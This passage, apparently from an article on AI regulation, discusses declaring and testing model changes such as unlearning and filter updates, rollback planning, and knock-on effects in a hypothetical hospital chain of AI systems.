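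The controls can also count as changes. CERRE's list of changes that might alter a system's risks includes unlearning, distillation and new settings for input or output filters. An operator who plans to erase knowledge every few months should therefore declare the erasures and the tests that will follow them. Rollback would fit easily into such a plan, because the operator could name the version to restore and the result that would trigger the rollback.

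A declared change can also cause problems in other systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to two others, one that advises on anaesthesia and one that watches for complications afterwards. The first system's maker retrains it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Its scores now mean something slightly different, so the other two systems may receive inputs that nobody tested them on. The monitoring system could get worse at spotting complications even though nobody changed it. If the hospital then restored the old version of the first system, it would also have to check whether the others had since adapted to the new scores.

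Neither set of rules was designed to keep a model from learning a subject. The FDA cares whether a device is safe and effective, and a manufacturer could probably satisfy it without testing what else the model had learned. A coding assistant like Composer would usually fall outside both sets of rules, but its operator could still borrow the idea by publishing the excluded domain, the tests, the limits and the reference version before the first update. Outsiders could then check whether the operator had quietly relaxed a limit after a version failed.
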